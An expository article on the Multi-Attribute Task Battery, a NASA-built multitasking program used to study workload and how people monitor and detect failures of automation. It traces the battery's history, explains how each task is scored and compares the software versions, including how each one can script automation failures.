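# The Multi-Attribute Task Battery in research on how people monitor automation

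## What the battery is and what it was built to study

The Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB, or MAT Battery in early papers) is a computer program that gives one person four jobs to do at once, each modelled on a task aircraft crews do in flight. The person watches a panel of lights and gauges, holds a drifting target in the middle of a window, retunes a radio on request, and keeps two draining fuel tanks near a set level. Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia built it around 1990 to study workload and how people organise their work under pressure. Psychologists soon also used it to test whether a person busy with three of the jobs would notice when a computer doing the fourth occasionally failed.

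### One minute at the screen

All four tasks share one screen. *The multi-attribute task battery for human operator workload and strategic behavior research* (Comstock and Arnegard, 1992) describes the layout in detail, and later versions have largely kept it. The system monitoring task, at the upper left, has a green light that should be on, a red light that should be off, and four vertical gauges whose pointers jitter around the midpoint. The tracking task, with its target and joystick, is next to it. The communications task, a short list of radios and their frequencies, is below, beside a diagram of tanks and pumps for the resource management task. A scheduling window shows when the tracking and communications tasks will start and stop, up to eight minutes ahead.

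The experimenter sets the workload. In the busiest condition run with students in *Operator Strategies Under Varying Conditions of Workload* (Arnegard, 1991), they had an average of two faults on the monitoring panel and one radio message per minute, in addition to the tracking and fuel tasks, which need constant attention.

A minute of the task might go like this. Both main tanks are at the correct level of 2,500 units, but each loses 800 units a minute, so the participant switches on a pump or two with the number keys and then returns to the target, which has already drifted off centre. About ten seconds in, the green light goes out. The participant should press F5. If they don't do so within 15 seconds, the light comes back on and the signal counts as missed. Then a synthesised voice in the headphones says a call sign twice and gives an order to change the frequency of one radio. Half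 of the messages are for other call signs, and the participant should ignore them. This one is for the participant's own call sign, "NGT504", so they select the radio with the up and down arrow keys and change its frequency in steps of 0.2 megahertz. Meanwhile the target drifts again, and the pointer of the third gauge begins to jitter around a point above the middle. No flash or sound signals the gauge's change, so a participant who is looking at the radio list will notice it only when they look back. After 20 seconds the gauge returns to normal by itself.

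Arnegard's hardest condition, counting lights, gauges and messages, had about as many events a minute as researchers now use in an easy condition. Pontiggia, Gomez-Merino and colleagues (2024), in *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels*, reviewed 19 studies that compared an easy with a hard setting and found a median of 3 events a minute in the easy setting and 23.5 in the hard one.

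Participants cannot predict the faults, but the experimenter sets them all in advance in a scenario script, a file that lists each event, the task it belongs to and the second at which it happens. Participants who run the same script therefore see the same faults at the same times. The program records performance on each task separately.

### Why Langley built it

Ruth Arnegard was a doctoral student in psychology at Old Dominion University in Norfolk, Virginia, working on a NASA grant, and J. Raymond Comstock of Langley wrote the software. Pilots have little to do during long stretches of automated cruising and a great deal to do during short stretches such as landing. They cope partly by postponing some tasks, handing others to a colleague or a machine, and reordering the rest. Arnegard wanted to study this kind of strategic behaviour, which she defined as any action, or deliberate inaction,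 an operator takes to change the structure of the tasks, the sequence of responses or the division of attention in order to keep the workload manageable, deal with something unexpected or reach the goal safely.

Observing that in a laboratory requires tasks that allow it. Two programs from another NASA centre, Ames in California, came close. Window/PANES (short for Workload/PerformANcE Simulation) showed a simple flying task in four windows: tracking in heading, altitude and speed, a map, a set of gauges, and a space for written messages. SCORE (Strategic Control of Response Efficiency) combined tracking, monitoring and scheduling, and let participants preview the coming workload and temporarily automate parts of the work. Arnegard found two shortcomings in these programs. Neither readily offered spoken messages, so participants received all their information visually, whereas pilots also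 have to listen to air traffic control. Their problems also had answers that were simply right or wrong, which left little room for strategy.

The communications task filled the first gap and the resource management task the second. The pump rates allow different solutions to the fuel task. A main tank loses 800 units a minute, and a pump from one of the unlimited reserve tanks brings in only 600. A pump from one of the smaller side tanks brings in 800, but the side tank starts with only about 1,000 units and would run dry in 75 seconds unless another pump refilled it. A participant can build up a surplus before a busy spell and then leave the tanks alone, or make small corrections all the time. Both approaches can keep the level near 2,500 units, and researchers can tell from the recorded key presses which one the participant chose.

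Comstock and Arnegard also listed the scheduling window and the choice between manual and automatic control as new. That seems overstated, since by Arnegard's own description SCORE already had a version of each. The battery's real additions were sound and an open-ended problem.

The documents show that the battery originated at Langley. Arnegard prepared the 1991 report for Langley, and the 1992 memorandum has Langley on its title page. Later writers have sometimes placed the battery's origin at Ames because of its forerunners.

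Comstock and Arnegard also had a practical aim. They wanted tasks that resemble flying closely enough to be relevant but that people who have never flown can do, with full control for the experimenter and a score for every task. Few laboratories have pilots available, and Vogl, McCurry and colleagues (2024) point out in *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* that few flight simulators are both free and able to produce data good enough for research. The tasks are quick to learn. In Arnegard's first experiment, the demonstrations lasted from two and a half minutes for tracking, for people who had used a mouse before, to seven minutes for resource management. The battery does not closely reproduce a cockpit. *Mental Workload in Neuropsychology*, a paper on adults with HIV, treats this low fidelity as an advantage because tracking and the other tasks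 could be used with people who had no flying experience.

In Arnegard's main experiment, 24 students completed four 64-minute sessions. Their performance improved with practice and fell as the workload increased. They also developed a strategy for the fuel task that made the heaviest periods easier to manage, but Arnegard found that this strategy was associated with errors of complacency. Research with the battery therefore involved complacency from the start, and that subject later made the battery well known among automation researchers.

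### Workload, reliability and complacency

Task load is the demand that the experimenter sets: how many tasks run, how often something happens in them, and how hard each one is. Workload is the burden that demand places on a particular person. Arnegard took this idea from Sandra Hart of NASA Ames, who in 1987 defined a pilot's workload as the cost to the operator of meeting the requirements of the job, and held that it depends on skill, strategy, effort and emotional response as well as on the job itself. Two participants can run the same script, but the one who has found an easier way to run the pumps will have a lower workload. Researchers can therefore read the task load off the script, but they have to measure workload through ratings, performance or physiological signs such as heart rate.

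Supervisory control is work in which a person oversees automated processes and steps in when needed. Much of modern flying is supervisory control, because automation takes over tasks for which the pilot remains responsible and must therefore monitor. How heavy that monitoring duty is depends on automation reliability, which in this literature means the share of malfunctions that the automation detects and corrects by itself. In the experiments reported in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), the more reliable automation corrected 14 of the 16 malfunctions in each ten-minute block, a reliability of 87.5 percent. The two it left uncorrected are automation failures, and the detection rate is the share of such failures to which the operator responds correctly in time. The system works normally most of the time, since the 87.5 percent is a share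 of malfunctions and not of time.

People can become worse at detecting rare signals the longer they keep watch. This decline, called the vigilance decrement, can appear when a person has a single dull display to watch and nothing else to do.

Complacency is harder to define, and its meaning has shifted. Earl Wiener, who studied automation in airliners, described it in 1981 as a psychological state marked by a low index of suspicion. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects incident reports from pilots and controllers, already had a category for it, which its 1976 coding manual defined as self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) used nearly the same words. These definitions describe a state of mind, which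 is hard to study in experiments because an experimenter can observe a missed gauge but not an unjustified assumption. Parasuraman and colleagues adopted the manual's wording but remarked that the term remained poorly defined.

In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed a working definition of complacency based on behaviour, where Wiener had defined it as a state of mind. Under their definition, a person is complacent when they monitor an automated system less often than some standard or optimum requires, and this has a directly observable effect on the system's performance, usually a malfunction that the person misses or catches late. This is easier to test than Wiener's definition, but it needs a standard for how much monitoring is enough, and researchers still disagree about how to set one.

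The same review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), also concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. An older view was nearly the opposite. Arnegard had used "automatic complacency", a phrase from a 1978 paper, to describe the boredom and underload of pilots when automation leaves them too little to do. If the later view is right, researchers studying complacency should keep their participants busy, which the battery was designed to do.

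### How it became a test of monitoring

Researchers could not use the original software to study how people monitor automation. Vogl and colleagues note that it could automate tracking and resource management, but not communications or system monitoring. When a task was automated, the participant had nothing to do in its window, so there was no automation failure to detect.

Parasuraman's group at the Catholic University of America in Washington, working under contracts from the US Navy and NASA Langley, changed the program so that the computer could run any of three tasks: tracking, system monitoring and resource management. In their first experiment with it, they mainly wanted to know whether short periods of automation help people with the remaining work. To give participants something to supervise, they built small slips into the automation: a target that drifted slowly, a late response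 to a gauge, a pump switched off too late. Participants reported the slips only after a block had ended, so this rough check tested memory as much as monitoring. They recalled half of the slips in tracking, 40 percent in system monitoring and a quarter in resource management.

The next experiment in the same report focused on automation failures. The computer monitored the gauges and corrected most malfunctions, while the participant tracked the target and managed the fuel by hand. When the automation failed, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the only sign of trouble was a pointer hovering in the wrong place until the participant pressed the right key or the time ran out. A fuller paper in 1993 made this design famous, with one automated task that sometimes fails while the participant is busy with the others.

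The battery is well suited to studying how people monitor automation. The script fixes the number and timing of the failures, so the experimenter knows exactly how many there were to find, which is seldom true of a real cockpit. Scores on the manual tasks also help to show whether a participant who missed a failure was busy with another task or had stopped trying. NASA officially describes its revised version, the *Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB-II)*, as a tool for research on multiple-task performance, including the effects of automation.

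### How widely researchers use it

A Google Scholar search in April 2018 returned 681 publications that refer to the battery, 86 of them from the 1990s, 231 from the 2000s and more than 360 from 2010 onwards. Miller (2010), in *U.S. Air Force-Developed Adaptation of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery*, called it a "keystone" of research on workload and on trust in automation.

More recent counts are much smaller because they are stricter. Pontiggia and colleagues searched PubMed, an index of mainly medical research, and found 32 publications from 2005 to the end of 2023. Prasetyo (2024), in *The use of multi-attribute task battery in mental workload studies*, searched four databases for the battery's full name and found 111 records, including duplicates. Excluding conference papers, reports and articles that were not available in full left 31 journal articles to analyse. These are counts of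 publications, not experiments, and a publication can mention the battery without using it. Still, use of the battery has clearly not declined. *Machine learning performance in EEG-based mental workload classification across task types*, a 2025 systematic review, lists it among the widely used multitasking tests.

Only about a quarter of Prasetyo's 31 articles concern aviation. Researchers have used the battery to test whether antihistamines impair people at simulated cabin pressure, how alcohol and lost sleep affect multitasking, and whether training on action video games improves multitasking. One group had divers perform the battery in a water tank while breathing different gas mixtures. The goal of thirteen of the articles was to measure or estimate mental workload.

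None of the 31 studies has the detection of automation failures as its stated aim, probably more because of how the search was done than because of what the field studies. Prasetyo searched titles, abstracts and keywords for the battery's full name, which early work on complacency did not always use. In their 1992 report, for example, Parasuraman and colleagues called their set-up a "multi-task flight simulation" and gave its source only in a reference. A search by name is therefore likely to miss some of the studies that made the battery important for research on automation.

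## The four tasks and how each is scored

Each task has its own rule for a correct response and its own units. Gauge monitoring is scored in percentages and seconds, tracking in pixels, and tank management in units of fuel. The basic rules have changed little since 1991, and Vogl and colleagues still describe the same four tasks, performed at the same time, as the classic form of the battery. Researchers have more freedom in how they score performance, and two reasonable ways of scoring the same session can lead to different conclusions about who did better.

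### System monitoring

In Arnegard's version, participants press F1 to F4 for the four gauges, F5 for the green light and F6 for the red one. A gauge's pointer normally stays within one scale unit of the centre, and participants press the same key whether a fault shifts it up or down. Parasuraman's group presented the gauges as the temperature and pressure of two engines and renamed the keys to match, but kept the rule.

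After a correct press, a light returns to normal at once. A gauge's pointer jumps to the centre and stays still for about a second, and a yellow bar lights up below it. After a miss, the screen doesn't show that there was a fault, so the participant may never find out.

Arnegard allowed 15 seconds to respond to a light and 20 to respond to a gauge. Parasuraman and colleagues allowed 10 seconds for a gauge, the limit used in the complacency studies. *The Multi-Attribute Task Battery II (MATB-II) Software for Human Performance and Workload* (Santiago-Espada, Myer and colleagues, 2011), the guide to NASA's revised version, lists standard limits of 10 seconds for gauges and 15 for lights. Experimenters can choose any limit from 10 to 60 seconds.

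The detection rate depends heavily on the time limit. Suppose a participant glances at the gauges exactly once every 15 seconds and recognises a fault immediately. With a 20-second limit, they will catch every fault. With a 10-second limit, they will catch only two thirds, because a fault that starts just after one glance can end before the next. Two studies using these limits would therefore report different detection rates for a participant who monitors equally well in both.

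The limit also affects response time, which researchers average over the faults that the participant detected. A shorter limit turns the slowest detections into misses, which lowers the average. When a gauge fault times out after 10 seconds, MATB-II writes −10 in the response-time column of its data file. If a participant detects nine faults in 4 seconds each and misses the tenth, the correct mean is 4 seconds, but an analyst who forgets to remove the −10 will get 2.6 seconds.

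Response times for lights and gauges should be averaged separately, because an average over all six indicators depends partly on how many faults of each kind the experimenter put in the script. In the first hour of Arnegard's main experiment, in the easiest condition, participants took an average of 1.9 seconds to respond to the red light and 3.7 seconds to notice that the green light had gone out. Arnegard's explanation is that the red light was the only red thing on the screen, whereas participants had to notice that one of several green items was missing. They took longer still to respond to the gauges.

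Response time can also show differences between conditions when detection rates are too high to vary much. In a test of eight students by Parasuraman and colleagues, people who did the monitoring task alone or with one other task detected more than 93 percent of the faults, but their response times still differed clearly between those conditions.

A false alarm is a key press when nothing is wrong. Most of Arnegard's participants averaged less than one per condition, but three of the 24 regularly pressed F1 to F6 in quick succession, apparently to catch any possible fault. Someone who did this every ten seconds would have a perfect detection rate without looking at the gauges, so detection rates should be reported with the number of false alarms.

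The number of false alarms is hard to turn into a rate because the task has no separate trials. A participant can press a key at any moment, so there is no obvious way to count the times they correctly refrained. Arnegard also found false alarms too rare for the standard analyses of signal detection theory, which measure a person's ability to distinguish signals from non-signals separately from their general willingness to respond.

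Researchers have not settled how to score a participant who notices a fault but presses the wrong key, such as the key for gauge 2 when gauge 3 has failed. Parasuraman and colleagues recorded these presses separately, found them rare, and left them out of the analysis in their 1993 study. Suppose there are 20 faults, and a participant presses the right key for 12 and the wrong key for two. The detection rate is 60 percent if the wrong presses count as misses, 70 percent if they count as detections, and 67 percent if the researcher drops those two faults. The choice makes little difference when wrong presses are rare, but researchers should report which method they used.

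### Tracking

The tracking task is the only one that needs continuous action. Arnegard's participants did it with a mouse. Parasuraman and colleagues compared the mouse with a joystick in a pilot study, with six people using each. They found no significant difference in tracking error, though with groups that small, a real difference could easily go undetected. They chose the joystick because people found it easier and it is closer to what pilots use.

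In their version, a sum of sine waves pushes the target around. In each direction, horizontal and vertical, the disturbance at time t has the form

d(t) = a₁ sin(2πf₁t) + a₂ sin(2πf₂t) + …

where each a is the size of a wave and each f its frequency. The frequencies are "nonharmonic", meaning that they are not whole multiples of one basic frequency, so the combined movement takes a long time to repeat and looks random. It isn't random, however. Every participant can face exactly the same disturbance, which makes their scores comparable.

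The experimenter can make the task harder by raising the highest frequency in the sum. Parasuraman and colleagues tried 0.016, 0.064 and 0.112 hertz, at which the fastest wave completes a cycle in about 62, 16 and 9 seconds. Error increased with frequency. They kept the middle value for their later work so that they could make the task easier or harder.

The joystick works by rate control (also called first-order or velocity control), so its position sets the target's speed. If the participant tilts the stick slightly to the left, the target moves slowly left for as long as they hold it there, and tilting it further makes the target move faster. To stop the target, the participant has to return the stick to the middle, preferably a little before the target reaches the centre, and by then the disturbance is pushing the target somewhere else. Someone who looks away to read a gauge can't leave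 the stick in a safe position, because no fixed position will cancel a disturbance that keeps changing.

The usual score is RMS error, the square root of the average squared distance from the centre. Parasuraman and colleagues recorded the target's position ten times a second and calculated

RMS error = √[ Σ (xᵢ² + (K·yᵢ)²) / N ]

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the horizontal and vertical distances from the centre in sample i, N is the number of samples, and K converts vertical pixels into horizontal ones, because pixels on the screens of the time were not square. A score of zero means the target never left the centre.

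Squaring gives large errors much more weight than small ones. One second with the target 100 pixels away adds as much to the sum of squared errors as 100 seconds at 10 pixels. If a participant tracks almost perfectly but occasionally stops tracking to manage the fuel, these short interruptions can account for most of their RMS error.

Time on target is the share of time that the target spends inside the central box. It reflects how long the target was outside the box, but not how far it went. It also can't distinguish a participant who holds the target at the exact centre from one who lets it drift just inside the edge. RMS error is the better measure of precision, but time on target is closer to what Arnegard asked participants to do, which was to keep the target inside the box and bring it back quickly if it left. She nevertheless scored the task by RMS error.

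Even two RMS errors may not be comparable. Parasuraman and colleagues calculated one for every second and averaged these over blocks of five or ten minutes. Arnegard calculated one for every 15 seconds and, in her first experiment, took the median over four minutes. An average of many short RMS errors is generally lower than a single RMS error for the whole block. If the error is 10 pixels in half of the seconds and 50 in the other half, the average is 30 but the RMS error for the block is 36. MATB-II samples the position every 50 milliseconds and by default writes a score every 15 seconds, along with the number of samples and the sum of the squared distances. Researchers can use these to calculate a single RMS error for any longer period. The result is still in pixels, so it depends on the screen.

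### Communications

In Arnegard's version, the participant's own call sign, NGT504, stays on the screen throughout. The screen lists the radios as NAV1, NAV2, COM1 and COM2, but the spoken orders use phrases such as "second navigation", so the participant also has to match each phrase to its label.

Messages for other call signs make participants listen to the content instead of reaching for the arrow keys at the first sound of a voice. They also make false alarms possible, since a participant may retune a radio in response to a message meant for someone else. Arnegard's participants never did this in the main experiment. They made no more channel or frequency errors when the workload was higher, but they responded more slowly when they had to track at the same time.

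That delay may mean participants had less attention to spare for the message. But they also had to answer the radio with their left hand, because they were all right-handed and held the mouse in their right. Arnegard thought this might have made the hardest condition harder, and she suggested testing a version in which people reply by voice.

Response time in this task can be measured to different points, such as the participant's first action or the completed frequency change. In a sample record in the MATB-II guide, a message starts 15 seconds into the session, and the participant selects the right radio at 20.8 seconds and confirms the new frequency at 27.0. The response time is therefore 5.8 seconds by the first measure and 12 seconds by the second. Both figures include listening time because timing starts with the message, which can last ten seconds, so Santiago-Espada and colleagues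 set a longer standard limit for this task, 30 seconds. The time to completion also depends on how far the frequency has to move. With Arnegard's steps of 0.2 megahertz, a change of 2 megahertz takes ten key presses and a change of 0.4 takes two.

For accuracy, MATB-II records whether the participant chose the right radio and whether they set the right frequency. If the participant correctly ignores a message for another aircraft, the program marks both as correct. So if half the messages are for other aircraft, a participant who ignores the radio completely will still score 50 percent. Researchers should therefore report the detection rate and errors for messages to the participant's own call sign separately from false alarms for messages to other aircraft.

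### The scheduling display

The scheduling display shows the next eight minutes on two timelines, one for tracking (marked T) and one for communications (marked C). Thick bars mark when the participant will have to do the task, and thin lines mark when they won't. The display also shows how much time has passed.

The display can show, for example, that tracking and communications will both start in two minutes and continue for five. It doesn't show when a radio message will come within that period, and it has no line for the gauges or the pumps. It therefore helps people plan for a busy period without revealing any of the events they are supposed to detect.

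The display has no score because participants never have to respond to it. Eye tracking could show whether they look at it. Without eye tracking, the best evidence is what they do before a busy period, and the fuel task gives them the most to do then.

### Resource management

The two main tanks, A and B, which the participant has to keep at 2,500 units, hold up to 4,000 each. The side tanks, C and D, hold up to 2,000. The reserve tanks, E and F, never run out. Eight pumps connect them, and each works in only one direction:

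| Pump | From | To | Units a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | A | 800 |
| 2 | E | A | 600 |
| 3 | D | B | 800 |
| 4 | F | B | 600 |
| 5 | E | C | 600 |
| 6 | F | D | 600 |
| 7 | A | B | 400 |
| 8 | B | A | 400 |

Pressing a pump's number turns the pump on or off. A pump that is on shows green, and a list beside the tanks gives its rate. All the pumps leading into a full tank switch off, as do all the pumps leading out of an empty one, and they stay off until the participant restarts them. The experimenter can also make a pump fail for a while, which turns it red. After the repair the pump is off, even if it was on before the failure, so a participant who doesn't check may believe that it is running again.

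There is no time limit and no single correct response. The arithmetic is the same on both sides of the diagram. Tank A loses 800 units a minute, and pump 1 replaces exactly that amount from tank C, so the level of A stays constant while pump 1 is running. Tank C then loses 800 units a minute. If the participant also turns on pump 5, it adds 600 units a minute to C, which then loses only 200. A full tank C holds 2,000 units, so it lasts ten minutes at that rate. As Arnegard pointed out, a participant who sets up both sides like this can leave the fuel task alone for up to ten minutes with no change in the main tanks.

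Tank C starts only half full, however, so the participant has to prepare. Suppose that A is at 2,500 and C at 1,000, and that the scheduling display shows a busy period starting in two minutes. The end of the period may still be beyond the edge of the display, but in Arnegard's main experiment the busiest periods lasted eight minutes, so the participant prepares for eight. One way to get ready is this:

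1. Turn on pumps 1, 2 and 5 for 30 seconds. Tank A gains 600 units a minute and rises to 2,800. Tank C loses 200 a minute and falls to 900.
2. Turn off pump 1 for the next 90 seconds. Pump 2 alone can't quite keep up with the drain, so A loses 200 units a minute and returns to 2,500. Meanwhile pump 5 fills C at 600 a minute, to 1,800.
3. Turn pump 1 back on and pump 2 off. Tank A now stays at 2,500, and C lasts nine minutes.

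This takes six key presses for tank A and six more for tank B. The participant then doesn't need to touch the pumps during the busy period unless one fails, and tank C still has 200 units left at the end. Another participant might leave pump 2 on and use pump 1 for a quarter of every minute to make up the difference. This also keeps tank A close to 2,500, but it takes two key presses a minute for each tank, including during the busy period.

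Twelve of the 24 people in Arnegard's main experiment could describe their method afterwards, and all twelve described a cycle much like the one above. They built up a surplus, refilled the side tanks while it drained, then switched back. Many had also come to think of the task as managing one system instead of two, and did the same thing with pump 3 as with pump 1.

Arnegard looked for this habit in the data by correlating the levels of tanks A and B. Nine participants had a significant positive correlation in all four hours, and they tended to do best on the fuel task in the busiest condition, where the group as a whole did worst. She took this as a sign that they had prepared for that condition. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The two tanks drain at the same rate, so a participant who neglected both would also produce a high correlation, and Arnegard had no record of who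 looked at the scheduling display.

The habit led two participants to change the pumps on one side and believe they had done the same on the other. They discovered the mistake minutes later. Arnegard reported these as "errors of complacency", but they were slips in a well-practised routine that involved no automation, so they are not evidence of complacency as later researchers used the word.

### Scoring the fuel task

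Arnegard scored the task by the average deviation of the two main tanks from their target of 2,500 units. Parasuraman and colleagues used RMS error, calculated over 30-second periods and then averaged. A third measure is the share of time that a tank spends within 500 units of the target. MATB-II shades the range from 2,000 to 3,000, and the number under the tank turns from blue to red when the level leaves that range.

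RMS error and time in range can rank the same two people in opposite order. Suppose that in a ten-minute block, one participant holds tank A at exactly 2,500 units for nine minutes but forgets it for one, during which it stands at 500 (ignoring the time it would take to fall and recover). The tank is in range for 90 percent of the block, and the RMS error is √(0.1 × 2,000²), or about 632 units. A second participant keeps the tank at 3,100 throughout, so it is never in range, but the RMS error is 600, which is slightly better than the first participant's.

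Which score is fairer depends on the instructions. Arnegard asked people to keep the tanks as close to 2,500 as they could, so a measure of distance from that level, such as RMS error, is suitable. In MATB-II the goal is to keep the level within the shaded range, so RMS error would penalise participants for deviations the instructions allow, such as holding a tank at 2,900.

The MATB-II files list the difference from 2,500 with a plus or minus sign, so a surplus of 400 and a shortage of 400 average to zero unless the researcher first removes the signs or squares the values. By default, the program also saves the levels only every 30 seconds, and a main tank with its pumps off can lose 400 units in that time. But the program saves the levels at every pump change as well, and they change at a constant rate between pump changes, so a researcher can reconstruct them for every moment of the session.

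Fuel scores differ a lot between people. When Parasuraman and colleagues tested eight students, RMS error on the fuel task seemed to rise as they added other tasks, but participants varied so much that the effect was not significant. They suspected that RMS error was a poor measure for this task, that participants needed more practice, and that participants were using different strategies. Asking the students about their strategies didn't help. Researchers can also count pump changes, but Parasuraman and colleagues note that the count means little unless it can be compared with some ideal way of doing the task. A low count may result from good planning or from neglect, so it is useful only together with the fuel levels.

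### What the tasks demand, and which ones the computer can do

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted their tasks to cover three kinds of mental work. They described system monitoring as perceptual and cognitive, because the participant has to notice a change and recognise what it means. They described resource management as cognitive and strategic, and tracking as perceptual and motor. They left communications out of this scheme because they lacked the equipment to run it. Communications mainly requires listening and short-term memory, because the participant hears each message once and has to remember the radio and the frequency while finishing whatever else they are doing.

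These labels describe what each task is meant to involve, but when people do several tasks at once, their scores also depend on which task they think matters most. Arnegard gave her participants no priorities and found it hard to tell afterwards whether they had set their own. In most cases, when someone did better than average on one task during an hour, they did worse on at least one other, most often communications. Parasuraman and colleagues told their students to treat all the tasks as equally important, but in the busiest condition the students still seemed to put tracking ahead of the gauges. A low score on the gauges may therefore reflect a decision to look elsewhere, and a researcher needs the scores from the other tasks to judge whether it does.

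In the version that Parasuraman's group made, the computer could do every task except communications. When it takes over a task, the participant's controls for that task stop working, but the display stays active. In tracking, the target keeps making small movements around the centre. In system monitoring, the computer waits four seconds before correcting a gauge, so the participant has time to see both the fault and the correction. In resource management, it follows a script based on how two laboratory members ran the pumps after more than 30 hours of practice.

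All three automated tasks could include small slips, but only system monitoring and resource management had a setting that made the automation less than fully reliable. System monitoring is much easier to score of the two because a gauge fault starts at a known second, has one correct key and ends at a fixed time limit, whereas a mistake with the pumps can take minutes to show up in a tank's level.

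## Choosing a version of the software

NASA's revision of the battery can't automate the gauges, so it can't be used for the kind of study that made the battery known to automation researchers. Several other versions can, but they differ in whether the automation ever misses a fault and whether the experimenter can choose when it does. Anyone planning a study of missed automation failures needs to check these differences first, because a script written for one version generally won't run on another.

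| Version | Maker | Language | Availability | Can the computer run the system monitoring task and fail at it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATB (1992) | NASA Langley | QuickBASIC | Published source code | No |
| Catholic University revision (1992) | Parasuraman's group | Modified original | Others had to rebuild it from the original code | Yes, at scripted times |
| AF-MATB (2010, updated 2014) | US Air Force | MATLAB | Finished program, closed code | Yes, at scheduled times, since 2014 |
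| MATB-II (2011) | NASA Langley | C++ | Public release, closed code | No, automates tracking only |
| TSU-MATB (2017) | Tennessee State University | MATLAB | Accounts of the code's availability conflict | Yes, with adjustable reliability |
| OpenMATB (2020) | Cegarra, Valéry and colleagues | Python | Free, open code | Yes, if the script sets up each failure |
| USAARL MATB (2024) | US Army | MATLAB | Finished program on request, closed code | It responds late but never misses |

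### How the versions came about

Comstock and Arnegard published the source code of the original battery, so any laboratory with a programmer could adapt it in the 1990s. They wrote it in QuickBASIC 4.5, a Microsoft language that is now too old for modern computers.

Parasuraman and colleagues modified the original code for their studies of automation. Among other changes, they gave each task its own script, so that they could change one task by editing one file, and added a menu for removing a window or swapping two of them. Researchers elsewhere who wanted to repeat their 1993 experiment had to modify the original code themselves.

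Other versions from that decade matter mainly for reading older studies. Hancock and colleagues at Minnesota removed the communications task in 1992 and called the result MINUTES. In 1997 Hancock and Scallen described STARFIRE, which laid the tasks over a three-dimensional scene for realism.

By 2010 the original needed replacing, and two American agencies developed replacements separately. The Air Force's AF-MATB kept the familiar screen but no longer required researchers to type in every event. They enter the number of events they want, and a script generator spreads them over the session without overlaps. NASA's MATB-II came out a year later. NASA lists it as tested on Windows XP, Vista and 7, all of which Microsoft has since stopped supporting. NASA did not release the code, so other laboratories can't add the automation that MATB-II lacks.

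Thanoon, Zein-Sabatto and McCurry wrote TSU-MATB in MATLAB, a commercial programming environment. Their program can read a participant's scores during the session and change the difficulty or the display in response. Vogl and colleagues say TSU-MATB was created partly to make the source code public, but their comparison of versions lists the code as unavailable. McCurry later worked with Vogl on the Army's version, which was developed from TSU-MATB. The Army's version runs on Windows, Mac and Linux without a MATLAB licence, and the Army laboratory supplies it on request.

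There are many smaller variants. *MATB* (Verdière, 2018) shares a MATLAB copy of MATB-II made at the French aerospace school ISAE-SUPAERO. *Python version of MATBII cockpit task with eye tracking* (Durant, 2020) announced a simplified program that omits the communications task and can draw arrows and highlights on the screen to guide the participant's attention. *Enhancing a Piloting Task Simulator with Real-time Performance Feedback* (Novstrup, Tynan and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator that can disrupt the autopilot and punish participants with shocks. Two papers that say only that their participants "performed the MATB" may therefore have used quite different software.

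### Which versions let the automation fail

Vogl and colleagues report that MATB-II automates only the tracking task. Among the events that Santiago-Espada and colleagues list in the manual, too, only those for tracking include an automatic setting. The events for system monitoring switch a light or move a gauge out of range, and the participant must then respond. However, NASA states in its catalogue entry for MATB-II that the component tasks can be automated or manual, which suggests that all of them can be automated.

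To try to get around this, a researcher could tell participants that a computer is watching the gauges, then script only the faults it supposedly misses. Participants would never see the computer correct a fault, so they would have no experience from which to judge its reliability. They would be doing the ordinary monitoring task with a misleading instruction.

Since its second release, AF-MATB has had a built-in mode for studying how people monitor automation. Miller, Schmidt and colleagues (2014), in *An Updated Version of the U.S. Air Force Multi-Attribute Task Battery*, modelled it on a 1996 experiment by Molloy and Parasuraman. In this mode, the two lights show the state of the automation and no longer need a response. When a gauge goes out of range and the automation detects it, the second light comes on and the gauge returns to normal within a few seconds. If the automation fails to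 detect it, the light stays off and the participant has to press the gauge's key before the time runs out.

In AF-MATB, the researcher sets how long the automation takes to correct a fault and how long a failure lasts. The script generator shows the planned events on a timeline for the researcher to approve. The researcher can also change the time of a single event, for example from 37.25 seconds to 10, and can therefore control both how reliable the automation is and when it fails.

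If the automation has already detected a fault and the participant then presses the key for that gauge, AF-MATB records a false alarm. Someone who is watching closely and reacts just after the automation can therefore be given false alarms for real faults. Before treating false alarms as guesses, a researcher should check how many occurred while the automation was correcting a fault.

The 2014 update also partly solves the problem of scoring mistakes in automated fuel management. In one of its two fuel modes, an automation failure lets a main tank drift out of its permitted range, and the participant responds by pressing a reset button. The time limit starts when the level leaves the range. In the manual's example, a tank stands at 2,481 units when the failure begins and at 2,281 four seconds later, below the lower limit of 2,350. The participant then has ten seconds to press the button.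 After that, the level is back in range whether or not they pressed it, so a miss has no consequences. Each fuel failure therefore has a start, a correct response and an end, as a gauge fault does.

The Army's version has a setting called "reliability", but it means something different there. In system monitoring the automation always responds correctly, and the setting only determines how long it waits:

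response time = time limit − (reliability ÷ 100) × time limit

With a time limit of 10 seconds, the Army's automation corrects every fault after 2.5 seconds at a reliability of 75 and after 5 seconds at a reliability of 50. At 87.5, it would correct every fault after 1.25 seconds, leaving none for the participant to detect. In contrast, Parasuraman and colleagues' high-reliability automation, which was 87.5 percent reliable, left two of every 16 malfunctions for the participant to find.

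This setting suits research on how people react to slow help. The Army's version can also take a task away from a participant whose score falls below a threshold, which is useful for studying when automation should step in. But this version's reliability figures are based on response times, so they aren't directly comparable with those from the 1990s, which are shares of faults. The feature table by Vogl and colleagues doesn't show this difference, because it has one row for whether a researcher can manipulate reliability directly, with a tick for AF-MATB, TSU-MATB and their own program.

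OpenMATB has a cross in that row because its basic version has no reliability setting. Researchers can still control reliability by specifying in the script which malfunctions the automation detects. OpenMATB's developers did this to reconstruct a ten-minute block from the 1993 experiment in which the automation detected nine of 16 malfunctions, or 56.25 percent.

### Writing a failure into an OpenMATB script

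OpenMATB has a central scheduler and a set of plugins, each a separate Python file. Each task has its own plugin, and other plugins handle extras such as rating scales or a connection to an eye tracker. The scheduler reads the script and loads only the plugins listed in it. A researcher can leave out the communications task, as Parasuraman's group did, by not starting it in the script. A programmer can add a task or measure by writing a new plugin.

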